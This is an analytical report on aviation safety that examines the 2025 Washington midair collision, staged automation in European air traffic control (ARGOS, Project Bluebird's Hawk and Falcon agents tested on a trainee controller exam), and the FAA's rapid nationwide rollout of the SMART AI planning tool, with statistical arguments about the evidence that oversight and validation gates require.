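Helicopter operators often did not know they were involved in these events. A helicopter without TCAS receives no warning when it triggers an advisory in an airliner, and the FAA had no established process for telling the helicopter's operator. MIT Lincoln Laboratory later examined 366 resolution advisories recorded within ten nautical miles of the airport over two years, and could confidently identify the other aircraft in only 123 cases. Of those aircraft, 56 were helicopters, nearly all owned by police or medical operators. One operator changed its procedures when it learned of its involvement.

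The Army was not collecting the data that would have revealed its pilots' habits. Defense Department policy required it to monitor flight data, but the programme had no funding. Until shortly before the accident, the brigade that flew these helicopters had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, and he could spend only half his time on flight safety. The brigade's pilots had filed no hazard reports in the previous year.

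### Proposals to move the route

In May 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided close to the site of the 2025 collision. Controllers at the airport then formed a helicopter working group, which proposed moving or removing the part of Route 4 beside the airport. The group repeated the proposal in later years. Members told investigators that higher-level FAA managers never explained why they had not adopted it.

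The group also wanted to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart to warn pilots where conflicts were likely. The FAA rejected this because it used the term "hotspot" for ground movements and its specification for these charts did not include them. A different word or a printed caution might have resolved the first objection. FAA rules also required an annual review of every helicopter route chart, so the matter should have come up each year. The agency could not produce a record of any such review for Washington.

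In 2023 the radar facility that directs traffic towards the airport also asked for a lower arrival rate, which would have reduced the need to send jets to runway 33. Its manager told investigators that the request was not passed to higher levels because it was "too political". Some FAA staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and a few spoke to investigators only when they had retired or were about to.

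### The findings and the responses

The NTSB found that the FAA's air traffic organisation missed many opportunities to recognise the danger. It named the placement of the route and the failures to review it and to act on recommendations as part of the probable cause. It also criticised the FAA for not fully applying its safety management system, its procedures for finding and controlling hazards. *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the NTSB's summary of its findings, criticises the Army for a system that left it unaware of close encounters and of routine flights above the permitted height.

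FAA officials acknowledged at the investigative hearing that they had missed the warning signs. The agency restricted helicopter traffic immediately after the accident and removed the stretch of Route 4 from its charts on 14 March 2025. It later used several kinds of proximity data to look for conflicts at other airports with helicopter routes, and in December 2025 it announced a single agency-wide safety management system. The Army told its Black Hawk pilots to stay 50 feet below a maximum height when their helicopters carried external fuel tanks, which can increase the altimeter error. It also began sending every near-miss report to the pilot's unit safety officer, who has to respond, but this helps only if pilots file reports.

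### Could anyone have picked out this place in advance?

After a collision, the encounters that preceded it look more ominous than they did at the time. The Journal's *NTSB urges ban on some helicopter flights at Washington airport* quotes Mary Schiavo, a former inspector general of the Transportation Department, who said of the 15,214 encounters that "this is beyond a hotspot". But that figure covers only one airport, so it can't show whether Washington was worse than others.

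According to the NTSB, TCAS issued 13.9 resolution advisories per 10,000 flights near Washington National from February 2020 to February 2025, below the national average of 21.7. The airport ranked 114th of 257, so a safety analyst who sorted airports by this rate would not have singled it out.

However, the ranking is a poor measure of this danger. It includes conflicts with aircraft of every kind, and it leaves out those below 900 feet, although a jet descending towards runway 33 is far below that height when it crosses Route 4. A jet and a helicopter could come within 75 feet of each other there without adding an advisory to the airport's total.

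Counting only the encounters at the crossing would not have been a quick solution either. Runway 33 received about 16 arrivals a day, and the 523 helicopter flights on that part of Route 4 averaged little more than one a day. If both kinds of traffic had been spread evenly around the clock, a helicopter would have passed the crossing within 30 seconds of a jet only about six times in those 13 months. The true number was probably higher because traffic comes in busy periods, but most of the 15,214 encounters must have happened elsewhere. A map of the PDARS encounters shows concentrations near the accident site and on the approaches to runways 1 and 19.

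The headline count did not point to this crossing, but the objection fails because controllers had already identified it. They knew of a near-collision there, had experience of the traffic and had made a specific proposal to move the route. Controllers elsewhere may have made similar proposals about places where no accident followed, so a proposal does not prove that a collision is coming. But this proposal was reason enough for the FAA to measure the gap and answer the group.

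### What should have triggered a review

The widest threshold was too wide to use as a trigger for review, because it would have produced about 13 reviews a day at one airport. The threshold of 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically would have produced about two reviews a month. ARIA was already sending reviewers about 24 events a month from the same area, so the extra work would have been small.

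The FAA could have required a review of the location as well as the people involved after each of these encounters, even if a pilot had accepted visual separation. For example, it could have required an office outside the tower to change the route, or publish its reasons for keeping it, after three encounters at one location within a year. That rule would have worked best on the busier parts of the river, but the runway 33 crossing might have taken a long time to reach three encounters.

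Even before any encounters occurred, a check of the route's design would have caught the danger where it crossed the glidepath. The planned vertical gap there was 75 feet. An altimeter could be wrong by 100 feet and still be airworthy, and both Army and FAA standards allowed pilots to stray 100 feet from the intended height. Either error could use up the whole gap. The annual review was an obvious time to find this by comparing the chart, the glidepath and the altimeter tolerances. The review could also have included the share of helicopters flying above the maximum height, which would have shown that the planned gap was often missing in practice.

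### Recommendations and new software

The NTSB made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA and eight to the Army. It asked the FAA to adopt an objective definition of a close encounter, publish a database of these encounters, promptly tell operators involved in one, and design helicopter routes with vertical separation from landing paths. It asked the Army to monitor flight data from its helicopters.

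In February 2026, FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame* reported Homendy's testimony to the Senate. She said the FAA was starting to evaluate its data but had not produced the simple definition of a close call that investigators wanted. The Transportation Department replied that the FAA had acted immediately on the urgent recommendations of March 2025 and would consider the others diligently. The Senate had unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, a bill that would turn many of the recommendations into law.

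Congress left for its August recess without acting on a final bill. Homendy (2026), in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, dated 27 July, credited Congress with significant steps but said that the country was "no closer today to addressing many of the serious safety gaps".

The FAA also plans to search its safety records with new software. Jalopnik's *FAA Announces AI Models To Fix Its Safety And Congestion Issues* reports that Foundry, a system made by the defence contractor Palantir, will combine data from across the government and other sources and look for places or practices with unusual risk. People will review its conclusions. The first year of development is estimated to cost $4 million.

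Software of this kind can probably find useful patterns. For the Washington investigation, FAA analysts used an AI model to sort controllers' mandatory reports by subject, and found several that described evasive manoeuvres on approaches to runway 33. But they did this after the collision, when investigators asked. The air traffic organisation already had access to most of the relevant records before then, and the main encounter counts were ready within six weeks of the accident. Foundry could make such searches routine, although it cannot search flight data that the Army does not collect. The FAA would also have to decide who must act on a pattern the software finds, and by when. When its managers received the working group's proposal years earlier, no rule required them to answer it.

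## Giving automation authority by stages: Maastricht's ARGOS and Project Bluebird

The conflict alerts at Zurich, LaGuardia and Washington could warn controllers, who still had to decide what to tell the pilots. Two European projects are developing software to make that decision. EUROCONTROL's control centre in Maastricht wants its new system, ARGOS, to handle some flights by itself. In Britain, Project Bluebird has tested two experimental programs with an examination designed for trainee controllers. Air traffic control already has a method for extending authority in steps, which it uses with every new controller.

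### How a human controller earns authority

New trainees at NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company, start with a five-month course called Area Basic. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the course as classroom study alongside about 30 simulator exercises. Trainees control traffic in an invented sector called Medway while someone else plays the pilots and an instructor guides them. In each exercise they are graded on six competencies: safety, controlling, planning, coordination with neighbouring sectors, communication, and "human factors", which includes resilience after a mistake.

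Trainees who pass this course must take a further one for their type of work before controlling real aircraft. They then join an operational centre, where they handle live traffic beside a qualified instructor who can take over at any moment. They may work alone only after another assessment, and their licence then covers named sectors. Maastricht's controllers, for instance, hold licences for particular sector groups, such as Brussels or Hannover.

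A controller therefore has complete authority over the flights in her own sectors and is responsible only for those flights. Plans for automation usually divide the work by function instead, transferring one function after another from the controller to the machine for all flights alike.

### What changes hands at each level

SESAR, the European programme for modernising air traffic management, describes this transfer in levels. *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (De Rooij, 2025), a Delft University of Technology doctoral thesis, gives the levels in the programme's 2025 master plan.

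| Level | What the automation does | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, low automation | Gathers and prepares information | Makes every decision and carries it out |
| 1, decision support | Offers possible solutions | Chooses one and carries it out |
| 2, resolution support | Proposes the best solution and carries out what the controller approves | Approves the proposal or substitutes another |
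| 3, conditional automation | Chooses and acts | Supervises, and overrides poor decisions |
| 4, confined automation | Chooses and acts silently within a set scope | Supervises when the automation asks |

The biggest change comes between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 a proposal waits until the controller approves it. At Level 3 the instruction goes out unless she stops it, so she has to notice a bad decision in time. At Level 4 she need not watch until the system alerts her, which works only if the system detects when it has reached the limit of its scope. That is hard to guarantee. The Cambrian signalling software, for example, stopped working without raising an alarm.

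De Rooij places European air traffic control at Level 0 today. The programme expects Level 2 by 2035 and aims for Level 4 by 2045. An earlier edition of the plan included a Level 5, with no human operator, but the 2025 edition drops it.

Urban railways have a similar scale, called grades of automation. At grade 1 a driver controls the train while protection equipment enforces the speed limit, as on the Washington Metro for most of the 15 years after the Fort Totten collision. At grade 2, to which Washington has returned, the train accelerates and stops by itself, and the driver watches the track and deals with problems. At grade 3 nobody sits at the front, so other safeguards have to replace the driver's view of the track. A staff member on board handles emergencies. Grade 4 needs no staff on the train, and WMATA is considering it for the Red Line.

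A driverless train that detects a fault in its equipment can brake, and standing still is usually safe. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so when automated air traffic control fails, a person or another system has to take over while the traffic keeps moving.

### What ARGOS does now

The Maastricht centre controls about 5,500 flights a day above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and north-western Germany. According to EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet*, the centre wants its next system, ARGOS, to show controllers the set of conflict-free solutions, propose the best of them and, under certain conditions such as night traffic, carry them out by itself.

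At the first level of the centre's own scale, ARGOS suggests a plan for every flight, and the controller approves it, rejects it or asks for another. If she approves it and the aircraft can receive instructions as text by data link, ARGOS sends them itself. At the second level, an algorithm assigns some flights entirely to ARGOS. The controller handles the rest and can take back any flight she wants. At the third level, ARGOS controls every flight and alerts her to those outside its "comfort zone".

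Only small parts of this are in daily use. Since 2020, the menus in which Maastricht's controllers enter instructions have used colour to mark occupied flight levels. In 2024 the centre added a display called LORD. It shows the combinations of height and heading that would be free of conflicts for the next eight minutes, but the controller still makes the choice.

In January 2026 Carvell and colleagues described ARGOS as not yet in operation. In August 2026 the factsheet still described all three abilities as future ones, but that is weaker evidence because it doesn't mention LORD, which already provides part of the first. Neither these sources nor de Rooij's thesis reports ARGOS choosing an instruction for a real flight.

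### Simple flights to the machine, complex flights to the person

At the second level, Maastricht divides the work by flight. De Rooij argues for this because automating one function at a time leaves the controller supervising decisions she did not make, on flights she has not followed closely. She may be bored for long periods and then overloaded when the system needs help. If the software has full control of the simple flights, she stays active on the others, and each flight has only one controller, human or machine. This is closer to a controller's licence, which also gives full authority over a limited part of the traffic.

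Dividing flights between the controller and the software is difficult because the flights share the same airspace. When an aircraft assigned to the controller is heading for one assigned to the software, the controller or the software has to resolve what de Rooij calls a mixed conflict. How simple a flight is to handle also depends on the aircraft around it. An aircraft cruising straight through the sector needs no attention until another has to climb through its altitude.

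De Rooij showed 15 Maastricht controllers still radar images, each with one added flight, and asked them which other aircraft made that flight more complex. The controllers largely agreed, mostly picking aircraft whose altitudes would overlap with the flight's and that would pass within ten nautical miles of it. An algorithm could therefore probably sort flights without separate settings for each controller.

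### Two experiments with Maastricht controllers

In *Flight-Based Control Allocation*, de Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024) studied how six controllers in a simulator would divide traffic with an automated system if they could choose freely. Each controller had the same 104 flights over about 95 minutes and could hand any flight to the system or take it back. The system suggested a division, using a different rule for each controller, but most controllers ignored the suggestions.

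The software controlled the flights for 77% of the total flight time, but the controllers still issued 51% of the instructions. They often kept a flight for less than a minute to give it a direct route, which the software could not do, and then handed it to the software. More automated flights did not clearly reduce the workload controllers reported.

The software did not resolve mixed conflicts, so the controllers had to spot them. One controller missed such a conflict until the short-term alert went off. He said the automated aircraft, shown in blue on the screen, had come out of "a sea of blue aircraft". All six controllers said they had paid less attention to the blue flights, although they knew they were still responsible for them. Delegation is meant to let controllers pay less attention to some flights, but this also makes mixed conflicts easier to miss.

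In a later experiment that de Rooij reports in the thesis, 14 controllers licensed for the Brussels sectors handled the same 25 minutes of traffic twice. This time they could not change how flights were divided between them and the software. In one run, the software took flights that stayed near one height, plus arrivals and departures for Amsterdam. In the other, de Rooij used a fast simulation to predict which pairs of flights would come close to each other, and gave each pair to either the controller or the software. In both runs, the software had slightly more than half of the traffic in the first 20 minutes.

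Eight of the 14 controllers had a short-term conflict alert in the first run, and none had one in the second. In the second run they spent less effort checking mixed pairs and more checking pairs of their own flights. Nine preferred the second division, two preferred the first and three had no preference. The total distance flown hardly changed.

The alerts are weaker evidence for the second division than they seem. They arose mainly because the software began the descent of Amsterdam arrivals too late. A standing agreement between control centres requires those aircraft to reach their lower height ten miles before a certain point, but nobody had programmed the agreement into the software. The second division avoided these late descents by giving the Amsterdam arrivals to the human controller. If the software had included the agreement, the first division might also have produced few alerts.

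Both experiments also left out wind and radio calls, and de Rooij designed the software not to fail. The experiments tested how to share traffic with reliable automation, so someone else has to establish that the automation is reliable.

### Two programs take the trainees' examination

Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, is working on that problem. Carvell and colleagues adapted the Area Basic examination for software over a year of workshops with controllers and instructors. The course's objectives come from British licensing regulations, so the programs had to meet a standard that already existed for people.

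The first candidate, Hawk, follows a decision tree that its developers drew up from training materials and interviews with experts. The second, Falcon, plans a path for each aircraft and improves it by trying many variations and favouring the better ones. Neither is a neural network, so both are easier to inspect than many systems now called AI.

Each program controlled traffic in three 30-minute exercises that the examiners had kept hidden, as they do with human trainees. An instructor watched each run, graded each competency on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and wrote a report explaining the grades. A certified assessor then read the three reports together and marked each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass.

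Before relying on such grades, Carvell and colleagues checked whether instructors agreed. They replayed 19 half-hour runs, some by human trainees and some by the programs, and at least seven instructors scored each one. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.64. W is 1 if all the instructors rank the runs in the same order, and it would average about 0.14 if seven instructors scored at random. The instructors were about as consistent on the programs as on the people. They had a shared idea of good controlling, although 0.64 leaves room for real disagreement about a particular run. Carvell and colleagues did not measure whether different assessors would have reached the same final verdict.

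| Program and date | Satisfactory in | Unsatisfactory in |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

Hawk's developers used the January reports to revise it. For example, the assessor had criticised its short-term planning, so they changed its rules to identify conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. By August, Hawk was satisfactory in everything except safety.

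### Why Hawk failed on safety

Hawk never lost separation, which on this course means aircraft stayed at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. The examiners still recorded six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe clearance. Carvell and colleagues do not say which of Hawk's two examinations these findings come from, but the safety grade was the same in both.

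Trainees learn to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if they never give another one. Suppose an aircraft has to climb through the height of another whose path it will cross. The controller can clear it to a level 1,000 feet below the other aircraft, then let it climb further once they have passed. If the radio fails before then, the climbing aircraft levels off safely. She could instead clear it all the way up at once because she predicts it will cross well clear of the other. This may work nearly every time, but it depends on the aircraft climbing as fast as she expects, or on her being able to correct the plan later. The examiners noted that Hawk, in its unsafe clearance, had applied the headings "retrospectively", which suggests that the instruction became safe only after a later correction.

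The taught method is fail-safe in the railway sense. The aircraft stay separated after a missed call or a slow climb, just as a signal shows red after a wire breaks. An agent that relies on accurate prediction can also keep them separated when its predictions are right, but it lacks this protection when they are wrong.

A count of separation losses could hardly have revealed the difference, because the three exercises lasted only 1.5 hours in total. By the 3/T bound, 1.5 hours without a loss shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is no higher than about two an hour. A controller with a rate anywhere near that would be extremely dangerous. The errors of method were far more frequent. If the examiners' comment covers all three exercises, they found one about every 13 minutes, which was enough to show a pattern in a single examination.

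Longer simulations could tighten the bound. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes Bluebird's simulated copy of London's airspace, which can run up to 200 times faster than real time. The air traffic organisations in CANSO's count had about one loss of separation for every 25,000 flights. To support a claim that an agent does no worse than this, testers would need about 75,000 flights without a loss of separation. At, say, 20 flights per half-hour exercise, that is 1,875 hours of simulated traffic, which would take a little over nine hours to run at full speed.

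Those nine hours would be well worth running, but they would only show how the agent performs in simulated traffic, and the simulation may leave out whatever causes a real loss. An instructor also couldn't watch at that speed. Carvell and colleagues are trying to turn "ensuring separation" into something a computer can measure. Until developers can do that, a person has to judge the agent's method by watching a small sample.

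### Would a pass mean the same for a machine?

Examiners can accept a small sample from a human trainee partly because they know a good deal about people. A trainee who handles Medway well can probably also tell when a pilot sounds confused or a thunderstorm has made the plan useless. Nobody can assume this about Hawk, and its good marks in the exercises are little help in predicting what it will do in situations its rules don't cover.

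The software's version of the examination is also narrower. Carvell and colleagues left out communication and human factors, fixed the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance, and had the programs send their instructions directly to the simulator. Testers could also switch off the wind. These simplifications are reasonable for early research, but they exclude some of what went wrong in earlier cases. At Zurich the telephones failed and the controller missed a radio call, and at Washington a blocked transmission cut the words "pass behind". Pepper and colleagues can make their simulated pilots misunderstand an instruction, but they leave radio failures and similar events mainly to future work.

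Repeating the examination creates another problem, because Hawk probably faced the same three hidden exercises in August, after its developers had read detailed reports on its mistakes in January. Carvell and colleagues describe only one set. The improvement may be general, since planning further ahead should help in other exercises too. Testing Hawk on a new set would show how much of the improvement is general.

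The examination may also be unfair to software. Falcon lost marks on controlling because it preferred efficient paths to the orderly, repeatable techniques the college teaches. If those paths were equally safe, the examiners were partly marking it down for being unfamiliar. But a supervisor who may have to take over needs to understand what the software is doing, and she will recognise a conventional plan faster. De Rooij cites research in which controllers' acceptance of automated advice depended more on how closely it resembled their own strategies than on explanations. That is a good reason to keep requiring conventional techniques for now, even if they are somewhat less efficient.

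A failure in this examination is therefore more informative than a pass, because a program that cannot ensure separation in simplified traffic is not ready for anything harder. Passing completes only the first stage of a trainee's education. A human trainee next handles live traffic beside an instructor. Pepper and colleagues' simulator offers a safer equivalent, because it can copy current traffic from a live feed and let an agent control simulated versions of the aircraft in a chosen sector. This resembles shadow mode, since no instruction reaches a real pilot.

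### Keeping the skill to take over

Human trainees can handle live traffic early because a more skilled controller sits beside them and pays full attention. Software would begin with similar supervision, but its supervisors may lose skill as it takes over more of their work. According to a study that de Rooij cites, controllers reported that their skills had deteriorated during the Covid-19 pandemic because there was so little traffic, and they needed extra simulator time to stay proficient with heavy traffic. Automation could have the same effect even if traffic does not fall.

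Dividing the work by flight should help, because the controller keeps the complex flights and practises on them every day. But as the software improves, it will take more of the traffic. De Rooij suggests giving the controller a minimum number of flights, even if some are simple enough to automate. This would give up part of the saving to preserve practice, which seems sensible. Controllers would still need simulator sessions with the automation switched off, because handling ten flights well is not quite the same skill as handling 20.

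Besides skill, a controller needs to know the traffic. In another of de Rooij's experiments, ten controllers looked for conflicts in simple still pictures, and then one or two more aircraft appeared. The time they needed depended mostly on the number of aircraft they had not seen before, rather than on the total. A controller who has ignored 15 automated flights would have to work through all 15 when the software hands them back.

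Neither experiment on sharing traffic tested such a handover, but something close to a failure happened by accident in the second. An automated flight did not carry out a climb, and a yellow warning appeared in its label. De Rooij did not measure the controllers' responses, but most seemed surprised and could not immediately tell whether the fault lay with the software, the pilot or the simulator.

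If the software stops, even an alert and well-practised controller may have too many flights to take over. In the Brussels experiment, one controller and the software shared up to 35 flights. The centre normally allows a controller in that combined sector 20 flights for a sustained period and 24 at a peak. If the software had stopped at the busiest moment, the controller would have had all 35 flights, which is 11 above the peak limit, and she had barely looked at many of them. The traffic came from a real evening, when four pairs of controllers handled those sectors.

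Maastricht hopes to use the workload that ARGOS saves to run larger or busier sectors with the same number of staff. But the more traffic the centre adds, the harder it becomes for a single controller to take over from ARGOS. The centre could limit each sector to what one person can handle alone, which would give up much of the extra capacity, or keep enough colleagues on call to split the sector quickly. Otherwise it needs a second automated system to keep the aircraft apart while people take over, and that system would need its own evidence of reliability. Night traffic is a sensible place to start because there are fewer flights to hand back, as long as the centre does not also cut the night shift to one controller, as Zurich did in practice on the night of the Überlingen collision.

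## An AI planning tool in daily use: the FAA's SMART, 2026

The FAA began using SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories), an AI planning tool, around Washington on 21 September 2026 and extended it across the United States 50 days later. The rollout was much faster than at Maastricht, which has been adding automation to its control room in small steps since 2020. SMART makes suggestions only to traffic planners. If a suggestion is bad, the only sign a controller sees may be more aircraft in her sector than she expected.

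### What SMART suggests, and to whom

When storms block part of the airspace, FAA traffic managers make many of the decisions about which flights to reroute and which to hold on the ground. They balance the expected number of flights against what each airport and sector can handle. Airline dispatchers plan routes for their own flights. According to the FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, the agency and the airlines often work from different data, and a clash between their plans may not become apparent until an aircraft is taxiing or in the air.

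SMART is meant to give all its users the same information. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reported at the launch that the tool combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic flow and controller staffing. It uses these to predict where congestion will form and to recommend routes and departure times. The stated aim was to reduce delays and cancellations rather than to improve safety.

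Davis, in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, explains that SMART uses predictive machine learning, not the generative AI behind chatbots. Some lawmakers have worried that it might "hallucinate" safety-critical information. The term fits chatbots better, but a predictive model can still be wrong about where a storm will be in two hours.

The developer, Air Space Intelligence, already supplies similar software to Alaska Airlines and other carriers. Its chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, said in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that a human traffic manager decides whether to follow each recommendation. FAA staff review every recommendation, and managers at local facilities can accept or reject it, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool*. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

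### From Washington to the whole country

At the launch, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said "we slow roll this" and doubted that travellers would notice a difference by Christmas. The FAA planned a 90-day evaluation around Washington's three main airports before a national rollout.

On SMART's first day, Don Beyer, a congressman whose district includes Reagan National Airport, called for the FAA to suspend it. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that a conversation with the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, eased some of Beyer's worries. But a week later, on 9 October, Beyer and more than two dozen other House Democrats asked the FAA to pause the tool. In their letter, which the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026) published, they asked for test results, training records and the measures the FAA would use to judge the 90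 days.

The following week, most of the Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate. They wanted it to examine the FAA's management of safety risks, its performance measures and its deployment strategy, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*.

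On 10 November the FAA extended SMART to all 22 of its en-route centres (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*). The 90 days would have ended on 20 December. Two weeks after the expansion, 24 House Democrats wrote a letter criticising the "sudden expansion of a largely untested system" and asking for the validation data by 30 November (CNA). Bedford answered questions about SMART at a House hearing on 1 December.

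### The ground stop of 13 November

Three days after the expansion, the FAA stopped flights nationwide for four to five hours. The FAA ruled out SMART as a cause. According to *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026), the FAA's reason was that SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

Bedford later gave a specific explanation, reported in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026). A contractor's technician in Arkansas was installing a router on fibre-optic lines. His first attempt had failed, and on the second he forced the installation through. The network became unstable and produced so many messages that they overloaded old copper lines. This is the FAA's own account, but it explains the failure without SMART, so the ground stop is poor evidence against the tool.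 The ground stop does give more reason to ask a different question from the November letter, about what backup the FAA would have if SMART failed, because SMART runs in the cloud and its users depend on a working network.

### What the FAA and its critics say

At the hearing, Bedford said the FAA was still validating SMART with airlines, to help them find better routes for their flight plans. According to MeriTalk, he said SMART runs separately from the systems in towers and en-route centres, and the FAA had embedded a safety officer in the project. He said the agency had expanded it because aviation users wanted to test it on routes outside the Washington region. Officials said operational testing, employee training and assessments came before the expansion.

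The large airlines publicly support the project. Delta's chief executive said his company was helping to develop it. Dave Riley, a retired controller, thinks the FAA oversells the tool but played down the danger because people will still separate the aircraft.

The critics object mainly to the lack of published evidence. In October, lawmakers said they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports. Several sources had told them that frontline safety staff learned of the launch a few days ahead or not at all. The controllers' union said it had played no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART and could not say how it would affect controllers, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*. The November letter also cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who questioned the pace. These remain allegations, but if staff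 believe them, a lack of complaints about SMART will be weak evidence that it works well.

Some of these statements are compatible. The complaint about short notice is about the September launch, while the officials' statement about training is about the period before November. Dated training records would show who was trained and when.

The expansion is harder to reconcile with the original plan. By Bedford's account, the trial widens on 10 November, and trying a tool in other regions is a reasonable way to learn whether it works there. But the FAA had said it would evaluate SMART around Washington first. Requests from airlines show that they expected to benefit, not that the first stage had gone well. When Representative Hank Johnson asked for the benchmarks that showed SMART was ready to expand, Bedford mentioned the safety officer and the separation from controllers' systems, but gave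 no benchmarks. A safety officer is a useful safeguard if she can halt the rollout, but in his reported answer Bedford did not say whether she could.

Federal rules on AI may also apply. A White House budget office memorandum classifies AI in "traffic control systems and other systems controlling physical transit" as high-impact. Agencies must test such systems before use, train their operators and obtain an independent review of an impact assessment. The FAA could argue that SMART does not control anything, while its critics could answer that managing traffic flow is part of traffic control. The October letter asked for the FAA's written decision on whether the rules apply.

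### What 180 rerouted flights can show

The FAA's main published result is that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights by 10 November, saving each an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That is an average of 3.6 flights a day and a total of about 30 hours of flying time saved. These savings are partly predictions, because nobody observed what would have happened on the original routes.

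The result concerns time and fuel rather than safety. Even if none of the 180 suggestions caused any harm, the FAA could say with 95% confidence only that no more than about one in 60 such suggestions is harmful, by the 3/T rule with flights in place of hours. The true rate may be far lower, but 180 flights are too few to show that. To show that rerouted flights lose separation no more often than the flights in CANSO's count, the FAA would need about 75,000 rerouted flights without a loss of separation, which would take 57 years at the Washington rate.

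Waiting until day 90 would not have helped much with this, because at the same rate the FAA would have had only about 324 rerouted flights and a bound of 0.9%. If all 22 centres reroute as many flights as the Washington area did, the FAA will reach 75,000 rerouted flights in about two and a half years, so expansion produces evidence faster. But by not waiting, the FAA gave up the chance to compare a completed first stage with a standard before many more people depended on the tool.

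The bound also holds only if future flights resemble those 180, which came from one region over seven weeks in autumn. At fewer than four reroutes a day, reviewers had plenty of time for each one. They will have less when summer thunderstorms affect several regions at once, and the October letter cites research showing that overworked people tend to rely too much on automated advice.

Bedford told the hearing that 19 flights bound for Reagan National had to divert when a storm moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed. He said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners route flights around the storm. The FAA can test this claim without risking any aircraft, by giving SMART only the data available before the storm and checking what it recommends. The FAA should do the same for ordinary days, to find out how often SMART would have moved flights away from storms that never arrived.

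### How a route suggestion could affect safety

In *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the FAA's announcement of the contract, Bedford said SMART and the larger traffic-flow system around it would ease controllers' workload. If planning affects workload in this way, a bad plan can increase it.

Suppose one controller can safely handle 18 aircraft in her sector. Planners expect 14 at the busiest moment, and their forecasts have a typical error of two aircraft (one standard deviation). The chance of more than 18 is then about 2%. SMART suggests sending three more flights through the sector to avoid a storm. This raises the expected number to 17, which is still below the limit, but the chance of exceeding the limit rises to about 31%. All three flights may arrive ten minutes early and count as successes, while the controller has less time for the other aircraft. If two of those other aircraft lost separation,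 a record of only the rerouted flights would not show it.

SMART can also help through this path. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing (2026), a senator complained that airlines bunch their flights around the top of the hour, and Bedford offered SMART as a remedy. On the night of the 2025 collision near Washington, the controller sent the jet towards runway 33 to make room between arrivals. Better spacing planned in advance might have made that unnecessary.

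Good evidence supports parts of this path. Reroutes move traffic between sectors, and accidents such as those at Washington and LaGuardia show how little attention a busy controller can spare. But evidence is missing on whether SMART's suggestions have made any sector busier than it should be. In the public dispute, critics have not identified such a case, and the FAA has not offered the sector counts that could rule one out.

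An error in a shared forecast can mislead everyone who uses it. When airlines and the FAA plan from different data, their plans clash, but an error in one forecast doesn't affect them all. If they all rely on SMART and it predicts a gap in a storm that then closes, many flights may head for the same gap. A local manager could reject the plan, but only if she has another source of information or knows from experience that the gap is unlikely to last.

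### What a published gate would contain

A gate is a point at which an organisation compares the results of one stage with criteria it set beforehand, then decides whether to proceed. The Washington Metro's regulator used one when it held back automatic trains on other lines because of station overruns. The FAA could have published a short document before 21 September that set out:

- what the next stage would add, such as more centres, busier seasons or less review of each suggestion
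- how accurate the forecasts had to be, including in severe weather and with some of the data missing
- how often an accepted suggestion could be followed by an overloaded sector, compared with how often sectors are overloaded now
- what training staff had to complete, and how they would manage traffic if SMART stopped working
- which official would make the decision, who outside the project would check the evidence, and what results would halt the rollout

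The comparison with present practice matters because planners already overload sectors without SMART. Requiring perfection before approval could keep a tool that is better than present practice out of use.

The criteria can be modest. The FAA would need 300 consecutive accepted suggestions without a sector overload to claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% cause one. It had 180 at the time of the expansion. At the Washington rate, it would have reached 300 after about 83 days, within the planned 90.

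### Records for an auditor

The October letter asked whether the FAA records which recommendations staff accept or override, and whether those records go into its National Traffic Management Log. An auditor would need those records and several others.

| Record | What an auditor could learn |
|---|---|
| Every suggestion, with the input data and software version | Whether a bad suggestion came from a poor forecast or out-of-date information |
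| Each reviewer's decision, reason and time taken | What mistakes people caught, and how carefully they looked |
| Predicted and actual traffic in every affected sector | Whether a reroute moved congestion somewhere else |
| Outages and missing data | How planners coped without SMART |
| Controllers' and pilots' reports from the same sectors and times | Problems that the traffic counts do not reveal |

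Rejected suggestions show how much safety depends on the reviewers, but they are easy to leave out of an audit because no aircraft flies them. Suppose SMART makes 1,000 suggestions, 50 of which would overload a sector, and reviewers reject 45 of those 50 and accept everything else. Five bad suggestions get through, about 0.5% of those accepted. If a year later the software is no better but reviewers have come to trust it and reject only 25 of the 50, the other 25 get through, about 2.6% of those accepted.

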